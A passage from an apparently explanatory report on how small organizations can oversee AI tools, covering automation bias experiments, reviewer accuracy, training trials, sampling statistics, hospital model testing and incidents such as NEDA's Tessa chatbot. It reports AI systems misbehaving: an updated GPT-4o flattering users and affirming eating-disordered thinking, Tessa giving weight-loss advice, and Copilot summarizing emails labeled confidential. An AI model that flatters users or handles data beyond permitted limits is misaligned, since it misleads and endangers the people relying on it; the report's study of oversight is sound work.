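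An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had much worse results. It gave 27 radiologists advice that they believed came from a new AI product. The advice was right for the first 10 mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review adds that these figures don't apply directly to practice, since the tool was simulated. The task may also explain part of the difference from the knee scans. Radiologists rate mammograms on a graded scale, and it is probably easier for advice to shift a rating by one grade than to persuade a doctor that an intact ligament is torn.

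Consistently wrong advice is particularly dangerous. In a 2023 experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. The researchers concluded that clinicians may be unable to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

### What language models change

Results for clinicians using language models are mixed, but several recent ones are favorable. In the randomized trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented details) in 6.5% of a model's responses. They usually spotted them, and their assessments with the model contained fewer errors overall. The 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so the true figure may be higher. In *Large language models enhance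 diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model diagnosed more accurately than students without it or the model alone, a result the trial describes as rare.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a review, describes a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when an advanced language model gave them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that generative models make this bias more likely because their fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves. The review calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

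Older research gives little guidance on how to organize human review. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of experiments on people working with AI found that explanations of the AI's advice made no significant difference to joint performance. Vicente and Matute cite it for the point that the best conditions for human monitoring are still not well established. Most of the experiments described here used simulated advice or models that newer ones have surpassed. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which benefits the people their advice affects, but it also moves the reviewer toward the lower rows of the table, where she has to accept almost every correct output for her review to help at all.

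### Experts and novices

Experts resist wrong advice better than novices in nearly every comparison. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced mammogram readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. In the knee-scan experiment, the odds of being swayed by the tool, whether toward a better or a worse answer, were 4.73 times as high for orthopedic doctors without sports medicine training as for the specialists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, found that more advanced training strongly protected against automation bias, though the sample was small.

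None of these people were experts in AI. Their domain knowledge, in this case experience in reading scans, protected them. But some evidence favors technical knowledge. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were extremely familiar with it. This is a correlation between self-reported familiarity and treatment choices, and clinicians who know machine learning may differ in other ways.

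Experts can catch more of an AI's mistakes than lay people do, but also reject more of its correct answers. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a pupil effectively. GPT-4 labelled each example yes or no, and the researchers arranged for it to be right 80% of the time. When participants saw only this label, the tutors rejected 34% of the wrong labels and the lay people 24.5%, but the tutors also rejected 20.6% of the right labels, against 13.4% for the lay people. The lay people were therefore slightly more accurate overall, at 74.2% against 70.3%, although the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and both groups were less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

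These results don't show that knowing the work makes people worse reviewers, because the tutors weren't really experts at this task. Without AI, they did no better than the lay people (69.6% against 71.4%). Everyone had just taken the same short course on effective praise, and the tutors' average age was only 22. People also spent just six or seven seconds on each example, and a caseworker who decided that fast would make little use of her knowledge of housing.

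Three of these experiments have enough published results to compare the reviewers with the standard they had to meet. The ratios below are calculated from those results.

| Reviewers and task | Tool's error rate | Errors fixed | Right outputs spoiled | Ratio (needed) | Accuracy of tool alone, then after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, knee scans | 9% | 67% | 0.7% | about 100 (10) | 91%, 96% |
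| Lay people, tutors' praise (Chen and colleagues) | 20% | 24.5% | 13.4% | 1.8 (4) | 80%, 74% |
| Trained tutors, tutors' praise (Chen and colleagues) | 20% | 34% | 20.6% | 1.7 (4) | 80%, 70% |
| Students, math puzzles (Puppart and Aru) | 50% | 15% | 28.5% | 0.5 (1) | 50%, 43% |

Only the clinicians improved on their tool. The main reason seems to be that they were better at their task without help, especially on the cases the tool got wrong. Without AI, the clinicians correctly diagnosed about 77% of the scans their tool got wrong, while the tutors were right on only 48% of the examples that GPT-4 misjudged, which is no better than chance. Automation bias affected the two groups similarly, as seeing the wrong advice lowered accuracy on these cases by about 10 percentage points for the clinicians and 14 for the tutors.

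This suggests a test the housing charity could run before it buys anything. The caseworker ranks some past applicants without the tool, and a colleague compares her list with the tool's. Where the lists differ, they look at the files together and decide which was right. If the caseworker was usually right, her review is likely to help. If the tool was usually right, the charity should be wary of letting her override it alone. But the files can't settle every disagreement, because nobody knows yet which of two families would have lost its home.

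### Does training help?

The EU's literacy duty assumes that staff who know more about AI will use it better. Some trials support this. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The workshop covered how language models work and fail, and the pupils practiced writing requests, judging the answers and following up. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the requests the researchers suggested left out essential information.

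Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor requests, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They were better at telling good answers from bad ones and scored modestly higher on the problems. They accepted good requests about as often as the control group did, so the workshop didn't simply make them more suspicious.

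The trial had 116 pupils, and timetables, not random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and if they were weaker students, the result overstates the workshop's benefit. Pupils' accounts of their own knowledge and habits didn't reliably predict their behaviour, so asking staff whether they feel more confident is a poor way to measure a training course.

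The Estonian experiment with math puzzles also tested training. Randomly chosen students spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. They then adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, against 55.9% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance with 36 students. But they rejected 36.8% of the right answers, against 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. They also said they understood ChatGPT better.

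Applied to the tool with 30 errors in 1,000 outputs, these changes would prevent about two errors and add about 170. This isn't a forecast, since people would surely behave differently with a tool that was right 97% of the time, but it illustrates why a course that makes staff more skeptical in general can backfire. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran experiments in which 131 people classified images with simulated AI advice. Those told to remain skeptical and review each piece of advice performed worse than those given neutral instructions. Participants also reported more trust in the AI after its advice had got worse.

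Warnings about error have done somewhat better. In the first of Vicente and Matute's experiments, with 175 students, people followed the AI's errors less when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. In their last experiment, people who received a general warning about errors and bias made errors on 32% of the samples where the AI was wrong, hardly better than the 35% among people who didn't. The warning helped more after the AI was gone, when people who had received it made errors on 15% of such samples, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. It therefore did more to keep people from learning the AI's bias than to keep them from following its advice.

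Earlier trials that Puppart and Aru summarize were more successful. A five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake in one trial, and reminders to verify answers did the same in another. In a third, a short text warned people that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, and over-reliance fell significantly. Unlike a general instruction to be skeptical, that warning told people when to doubt the tool. People who know this make more good overrides for each bad one. For the scoring tool, the most useful training might be half an hour on the kinds of household it handles badly, but the charity can teach this only if the vendor or someone else has identified them.

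Training can also help people decide when not to use a tool. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed short educational materials about ChatGPT to Australian adults without a university education. On a five-point scale, their intention to ask it riskier health questions averaged 2.42 after an animation and 2.69 after a set of images, compared with 3.12 in the control group. Appropriately, their intention to ask lower-risk questions didn't change. The trial had 592 participants and didn't measure what they later did. The advocacy group could use similar materials to teach its staff which questions to take to a lawyer instead of the assistant.

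Knowing more about AI may make employees overconfident, which makes them less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. A study reported in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* found that people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did.

It is unknown whether any of these effects last. The students, the people who classified images and the people who received warnings did their tasks soon after the text or instruction, and the French pupils did theirs two days later. Staff at a charity would need to remember the lesson months later, while busy and using a tool that had recently been reliable. Research reviews are of little help because, according to *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, they generally recommend remedies such as training without assessing how well those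 remedies work.

A small organization can run a rough trial by mixing a few wrong outputs with right ones at the end of a training session, then counting how many wrong outputs each reviewer accepts and how many right ones they spoil. Repeating the trial six months later would show whether the lesson had lasted. The trial could reveal a reviewer who accepts everything, but it couldn't distinguish someone who spoils 5% of right outputs from someone who spoils 1%, because across 20 right outputs the difference is less than one output.

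### When an override only triggers a second look

A reviewer can improve results much more easily when her doubts don't immediately change an output. Suppose she flags the same 64 or so outputs, 15 of them wrong and about 49 right, but a colleague rechecks each file before anyone changes it. If the colleague always reaches the right answer, the second check corrects all 15 errors and leaves the correct outputs unchanged. The threshold of 32 no longer applies, and any reviewer who catches at least one error improves the result.

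A colleague who checks the flagged outputs will make some mistakes, but she still reduces the total number of errors if she is right more often than the tool, which was right on about 76% of them. If she is right on 90%, she fixes about 13 or 14 errors and wrongly changes about 5 correct outputs, so the total falls from 30 errors to about 21. She should form her own view before she learns the first reviewer's opinion, or she may just agree with it.

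Second looks take time. At 15 minutes a file, 64 of them take 16 hours, which is a lot for a six-person charity but possible if the 1,000 applications arrive over a year. In the clinic, the second look might be a phone call to a patient whom the triage tool has labeled "routine" but the doctor is unsure about. A needless call takes five minutes and harms nobody. The advocacy group could hold doubtful emails for a colleague instead of deleting or rewriting them. These checks only work when the decision can wait, so they don't suit emergencies.

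For the same reason, the bar matters less for the AI note-taker. When the doctor rewords an accurate sentence in a draft note, the note usually stays accurate, so her false overrides take seconds and seldom create errors. She was also in the room and can compare the draft with what she remembers, which puts her in a better position than the caseworker, who wasn't there when the family filled in the form.

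A second review can't catch errors that the first reviewer doesn't flag. In the example, the first reviewer misses 15 wrong outputs, so her colleague never sees them. The charity may have to accept these errors if they are scattered. But if they all concern families staying with relatives, they have a common cause, which reviewers are unlikely to find by checking files one at a time, however carefully.

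## Finding faults over time with few cases

Some faults appear only as a pattern across many outputs. A caseworker who reads one file at a time can notice an absurd ranking, but not that rankings have become slightly worse since March. Finding such a pattern requires records and a large number of cases. A small organization can keep the records but may not have enough cases.

### Faults that don't show in a single output

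Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes and the data that the vendor used to build the tool becomes outdated. Suppose the charity's scoring tool was built on data from years when rents were lower. A family with €1,500 a month could probably find a home then and can't now, but the tool still scores that income as it did on the first day, and each score looks as reasonable as before. Chatbots can become outdated too. The Markup's *California colleges spend millions on faulty AI systems* (2026) reports that students say community colleges' chatbots often give inaccurate answers, and its headline quotes the complaint that "the chatbot is outdated".

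Bias against a group is also hard to see because it may show up only in how often errors happen, which a single case can't show. Suppose the clinic's triage tool makes errors with 10% of patients who speak little English and 5% of everyone else, and the errors look alike in both groups.

A vendor's update can also change a tool overnight while its name and screen stay the same. A doctor who sees one patient's result before the update and another's after it can't tell whether the tool changed or the patients differed.

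### How many cases it takes to meet one error

If a tool makes errors in a share *p* of cases and someone checks *n* cases at random, the chance of meeting at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Here (1 − *p*)^*n* is the chance that all *n* cases are right. Suppose the triage tool errs in 2% of cases and the clinic has 40 cases a month. A doctor who checks all 40 has a 55% chance of encountering at least one error that month. For a 95% chance, she needs to check 149 cases, or nearly four months' worth.

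This assumes that she recognizes every error she sees, and the experiments on reviewers give little reason to expect that. If she catches half of them, she needs 299 cases.

| Tool's error rate | Cases for a 95% chance of meeting an error | Cases if the checker catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

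The same arithmetic gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If a check of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the doctor finds no errors in 60 cases, the rate could still be nearly 5%, which would mean two patients a month in this clinic. If the doctor finds no errors in the 40 results from a vendor's free one-month trial, the rate could still be about 7%. These limits double if the doctor catches only half the errors.

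### Why comparing two groups can take nine years

To find bias, the clinic has to compare two error rates, which takes many more cases than meeting one error. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' error rates. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For error rates of 5% and 10%, the answer is about 430 cases in each group.

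If a tenth of the clinic's 40 cases a month involve patients who speak little English, the clinic sees four such cases a month and needs about nine years to reach 430.

| Error rate in the larger group | Error rate in the smaller group | Cases needed in each group | Time at four cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | about 430 | 9 years |
| 5% | 20% | about 72 | 18 months |
| 5% | 30% | about 32 | 8 months |

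The clinic could roughly halve the nine years by checking every patient in both groups, because a very large comparison group partly makes up for the small one. It would need about 215 patients who speak little English, which would take four and a half years, and the doctors would have to check more than 2,000 cases in all. But if the doctors catch only half the errors in each group, they would see error rates of 2.5% and 5%. With equal groups, the clinic would then need about 900 cases in each, which would take 19 years.

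A professor of statistics who took over the clinic's checks would still see only four of these patients a month. The professor could usefully warn the doctors not to read much into two errors among last year's 48 patients, but couldn't get the answer from the clinic's records any sooner. The vendor would also have updated the tool many times in nine years, so the result would cover a mixture of versions, most of them no longer in use.

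Comparing error rates before and after an update has the same limitation. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, the clinic would need about 430 cases from each period, which would take nearly 11 months per period to collect. If the vendor updates the tool every quarter, the doctors can never collect enough cases between updates.

The clinic can still find gross unfairness, as the last row of the table indicates. Finding moderate unfairness requires someone with more cases, such as the vendor or a group of clinics that pool their records. Forty clinics of this size would together see 430 of these patients in under three months. Some shared reporting already exists. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) describes a US patient safety organization that now collects reports of AI errors from care providers.

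### How many hospitals test tools on their own patients

Hospitals have far more cases than a two-doctor clinic, and many employ analysts. Nong and colleagues (2025, *Health Affairs*) studied how many hospitals use these advantages. In a 2023 survey, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify high-risk patients. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. The University of Minnesota, whose researchers did the study, reports a sample of 2,425 hospitals.

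Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own tools, had higher margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The hypothetical clinic has none of these advantages.

Newer federal figures come from the 2024 round of the same survey. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found that among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% had evaluated at least a few of their models for accuracy, 74% had done so for bias, and 79% had evaluated at least a few after introducing them. Fewer hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models, and the breakdown by type of hospital appears to use that measure.

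| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |

Belonging to a system makes more difference to bias testing than a hospital's size. Large hospitals are 9 percentage points ahead of small ones, while hospitals in a system are 31 points ahead of independent ones. That second gap widened between 2023 and 2024, when bias testing rose from 46% to 62% in system hospitals but only from 30% to 31% in independent ones. A small hospital in a system can presumably use the system's analysts and perhaps its data.

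These figures probably overstate how well the hospitals evaluate their models. Hospitals reported what share of their models someone had evaluated, but not whether there were enough cases to find a problem, so a bias test on 50 patients would count. About half the hospitals responded, and 21% of those using predictive AI answered "don't know" to the question about bias, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

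### How NEDA's chatbot came to give diet advice

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, was better placed than most small organizations to oversee its chatbot, Tessa. It had funded the university team that built Tessa, and the team included clinical psychologists. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version the team tested could give only replies they had written in advance. Tessa went live on NEDA's website in February 2022, and the company Cass ran it as a free service.

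Later that year Cass added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, as part of what its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". Tessa could now compose replies that no psychologist had seen. Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have agreed.

NEDA had warnings about Tessa. In October 2022, the chatbot advised Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organization, to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack" such as chips. NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws later said it came from a prewritten script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who had helped lead the original team, denied that the team wrote it. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an incident in early 2023 that did involve the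 generative feature, but Thompson didn't know which incident he meant. A dated log of complaints and the vendor's replies would have shown which one, and might have led someone to ask why a chatbot with a fixed script kept producing lines that nobody remembered writing.

In late May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa after hearing that NEDA was closing its helpline. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Its replies soon included advice that she could lose 1 to 2 pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She posted a warning on social media and sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours later.

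At that point neither side understood the fault. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* quotes Thompson as saying that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". She quoted Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to work out how a "closed system" had delivered such content. NEDA could stop the harm without an explanation, as long as someone had the authority to remove the chatbot from the website.

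Finding the fault was much harder. Thompson told VentureBeat that NEDA had seen nothing like it among 5,289 users, and that only 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages were off-message. She also said Cass had reported a surge of traffic from people trying to trick Tessa, so the rate in ordinary use is uncertain. At 0.1%, a reviewer would have to read 2,995 randomly chosen messages to have a 95% chance of finding an off-message one.

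Maxwell found the problem in one conversation because she asked about the subject on which a wrong answer would do the most harm. She also recognized the advice as dangerous, though she said it might sound harmless to most people. A handful of such questions, asked every month by someone who knew eating disorders, would have had a better chance of exposing the upgrade than thousands of random checks.

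### Silent changes since 2025

Something similar happened to ChatGPT two years later, on a much larger scale. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, without proactively announcing the change, which it expected to be subtle. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger pangs to a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout.

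OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch the sycophancy in a new model before releasing it. Its automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. A small organization can't run OpenAI's tests, but its staff can notice when the assistant's tone changes, and they should write it down.

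Some faults are too rare for one customer to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. The first bug initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. An advocacy group would have had to check 373 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one affected by the bug, and even then might have taken it for an ordinary mistake. Anthropic also found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own evaluations did not detect the decline. It deployed a fix for the first bug after 30 days.

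*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) measured how often models change without notice by sending hourly requests to 189 endpoints (the addresses through which other software uses a model) for more than four months. It detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the companies the researchers asked, two replied that they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. The method detects very small shifts in the probabilities a model assigns to words, so some of these changes may never have affected anyone's answers. But the charity's vendor may well build its scoring tool on another company's model, in which case the tool could change without the vendor knowing.

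This monitoring is technical work, but it is getting cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that costs a thirtieth as much as comparable ones and works on services that don't reveal those probabilities. One competent group could run the monitoring for thousands of small customers.

A 2026 fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows that correct settings aren't enough. Copilot's chat summarized emails labeled confidential, even though customers had configured the protections properly. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* reports that customers flagged the problem on 21 January and that Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February. According to TahawulTech, England's National Health Service received a notice about the bug but said the bug had not exposed patient information.

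The advocacy group could have tested for this without technical knowledge by labeling a dummy email confidential and asking Copilot to summarize it. But TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that the bug affected sent and draft messages, not inboxes, so a dummy email in the inbox would have given false reassurance.

### Checking a random sample

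The simplest regular check is to pick some cases at random and judge them carefully. The caseworker could number the month's applications, have a spreadsheet choose ten, and decide how urgent each family's need is before she looks at the scores. The draw has to cover the whole list, including the applications the tool ranked lowest. At 15 minutes a file, this takes two and a half hours a month.

After six months she would have checked 60 files. If she found no errors, the charity could use the rule of three to tell its trustees that the tool's error rate was probably below 5%, provided she would have recognized any errors. Few small organizations could make even this modest claim about any tool they use.

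The doctors can compare the triage tool's labels with what later happened to the patients. Once a month, the receptionist could list the patients the tool labeled "routine" but who needed emergency care within a week. This finds only the errors that led to an emergency, but those are the ones the clinic most needs to know about.

### Keeping a log

A log needs a line for each override or complaint, with the date, the tool's output, the final decision and the reason. It should also record how many cases staff reviewed and accepted, because eight overrides in a month is a rate of 40% if staff reviewed 20 cases but only 4% if they reviewed 200.

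A strong pattern can show up quickly in a log. Suppose families staying with relatives make up a fifth of applicants but six of the caseworker's eight overrides in March. If her overrides fell on families at random, a count this high would occur about once in 800 months. She and a colleague should reread those files, because the pattern could come from the tool or from her own sympathies. They should also expect some coincidences. If they compare 20 kinds of household in the same log, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about one will look unusual even when the tool treats them all alike.

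Complaints can reveal errors that staff missed. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found such mistakes in AI note-takers' output. A patient who reads her own record may be the first to notice that it lists a drug she has never taken. But a family that the tool ranked 84th doesn't know what its rank should have been, so it has nothing specific to complain about. A log of complaints is therefore much better for finding wrong facts than wrong rankings.

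### Rerunning a fixed set of test cases

Reusing a fixed set of test cases avoids much of the problem of small numbers, because any difference in the results must come from the tool. Alaska's court system did this with a chatbot that answers questions about probate, the handling of a dead person's estate. Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) describes how the team wrote 91 questions that court users might ask, recorded the chatbot's answers and judged how accurate and clear they were. After several rounds, the team kept a core set of 15 questions for ongoing quality control. People who know probate can write such questions and judge the answers without knowing about AI.

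The shorter set saves time but misses more errors. Suppose an update introduces errors into 5% of a chatbot's answers. A set of 91 questions has a 99% chance of including at least one of those errors, while a set of 15 has only a 54% chance. The formula behind these figures assumes the questions are drawn at random. A team that keeps the questions where mistakes would do the most harm should have a better chance of catching the faults that matter.

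The charity could invent 20 applications, run them through the tool, and save the scores. Including pairs that differ in one detail would also let it test for some kinds of bias without waiting years for real applicants. Two applications might be identical except that one family has its own room and the other sleeps four to a room at a relative's house. If the scores are the same, the tool probably ignores overcrowding, at least in families like these. The caseworker can write this pair in ten minutes, but she has to think of overcrowding first. Pairs also miss indirect bias, such as a penalty for gaps in employment, which disabled applicants have more often.

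Chat assistants word their answers differently each time, so staff should ask each question several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal. They should rerun the questions after every update they hear about, and also monthly, because NEDA's experience suggests they won't hear about every update.

### Agreeing in advance when to stop

Without a rule, people tend to treat each error as an exception, especially when the tool saves them time. The organization should therefore decide, while the tool is working well, what would make it stop using the tool. Some events should be enough on their own, such as a missed emergency or a confidential letter sent to the wrong address. NEDA could have decided to take Tessa offline after a single piece of diet advice until Cass explained where the advice came from. That rule would have applied in October 2022, seven months before Maxwell's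 conversation.

The clinic needs to count less serious errors. Suppose it checks all 40 triage results each month, expects about 2% to be wrong, and agrees to pause the tool if it finds three or more errors in a month.

| True error rate | Chance of a pause in any one month |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 78% |

If the tool stays as good as expected, the clinic will pause it needlessly about once in two years. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the rule will probably trigger a pause within a month or two. If it rises to 5%, the pause will come after about three months on average. These figures assume that the doctors recognize every error, so the real delays would be longer.

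The rule must also state who can stop the tool and what has to happen before it is used again. A sensible minimum is that the vendor explains what went wrong and the tool passes every case in the test set.

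## Protections built into the tool

A charity that checks ten files a month and has a rule for when to stop using the tool still depends on its staff to notice errors. The vendor can take over part of that work by building protections into the tool, which Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act lists as one way to provide for oversight. The vendor makes each change once for all its customers, including those who never open the settings page. Some of these protections work without any action by staff, while others only add to what a busy caseworker has to read.

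### Limits on what the tool will do

If the clinic's triage tool is unsuitable for children under two, it can ask for the child's age first and tell parents of younger children to phone the receptionist. Without that check, the clinic would have to enforce the age limit through its own office rules.

A vendor can remove such a limit or set it badly. NEDA's chatbot was probably safer before an upgrade let it go beyond prewritten replies. A limit can also be too strict. A chatbot that refuses every question mentioning suicide would be useless on a mental health charity's website, and perhaps dangerous. The vendor also has to know about a weakness before building a limit around it. The vendor won't make the scoring tool refuse to rank families staying with relatives until someone discovers that the tool ranks them too low.

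### Sources, confidence scores and explanations

A chat assistant that links its statements to documents saves the policy officer from having to find the evidence herself. She still has to judge whether the evidence supports each statement, but she can do that with her domain knowledge. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 people, who relied less on a model's wrong answers when it provided sources. But a link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim, and links may reassure someone who doesn't open them.

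A confidence score is supposed to show a caseworker which outputs to doubt. It helps only if the vendor has calibrated it, so that about 80% of the outputs marked "80%" are right. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with AI advice. Those who saw the AI's confidence were better at judging when to trust it, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. A caseworker may have that knowledge, so the score could be more useful to her than to the people in the experiment.

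Chat assistants can express doubt in words, and the wording affects how people use their answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions and a model's answers. When the model's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and answered correctly more often. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Customers can't easily run such tests, so the vendor should choose the phrase.

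Explanations have a poor record. The 2023 experiment in which a biased model misled clinicians also tested whether explanations would help. Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. For some predictions, the tool shaded the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
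| Good model | 75.9% |
| Good model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | about 64% |

The explanations should have exposed the biased model, but the improvement of about two points was not statistically significant. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations. Together, these results are a good reason not to pay extra for explanations. The caseworker may still need to know the main reasons for a score, either to meet a legal duty or to answer an applicant.

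### Making people decide first

To reduce automation bias, some tools delay their advice or hide it until the user has entered a judgment. Warnings and training don't reliably reduce this bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs with 199 people: users had to wait for the advice, click to see it, or make a decision before seeing it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

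*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found that, among 19 veterinary radiologists, those who had to record a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether the advice was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an opinion may have made them more certain of it. Recording an opinion first did not lengthen the task.

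The caseworker should still write her own view first, but the software should automatically send any large disagreement to a colleague, since the caseworker may be less inclined to ask for help.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A tool can also handle the cases where its confidence score is high and send the rest to a person, so staff don't have to choose which cases to check. The earlier reviewer catches half the errors and spoils 5% of the right outputs, a ratio of 10. With 30 errors in 1,000 outputs, she needed a ratio of about 32 to catch as many errors as she introduced.

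Suppose the tool sends her only the 100 outputs it is least sure of, and these contain 15 of the 30 errors. That is fewer than 6 right outputs for every wrong one, so her ratio of 10 is high enough for her review to reduce the number of errors. She fixes seven or eight errors and spoils about four right outputs, which lowers the total from 30 errors to about 27. At 15 minutes a file, the review takes her 25 hours instead of 250. If a second person rechecked the files she doubted, the total would fall further.

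Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a more sophisticated version on past mammograms with known outcomes from a UK screening program. Their system learned when to rely on the AI and when to defer to clinicians. Compared with the usual reading by two clinicians, it produced 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. A small charity has no records with known outcomes to use in setting the threshold, so the vendor would have to set it.

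Routing fails when a tool assigns high confidence to a wrong score. If the scoring tool undervalues overcrowding, it may score overcrowded families with as much confidence as any others, and their files will then never reach the caseworker. So a charity that uses routing still needs to review a random sample of the cases the tool didn't pass on.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

A second AI can check the work of a person or another AI. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records software. Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes in the background. A green check means it found no concerns, and a yellow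 bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics, where Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians at each. Outside physicians rated a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By the study's figures, treatment errors occurred in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the comparison is more reliable than either percentage.

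The physicians still found treatment errors in 33.6% of the visits where the tool's final treatment check was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. A doctor who took green to mean "correct" would risk the omission errors described earlier.

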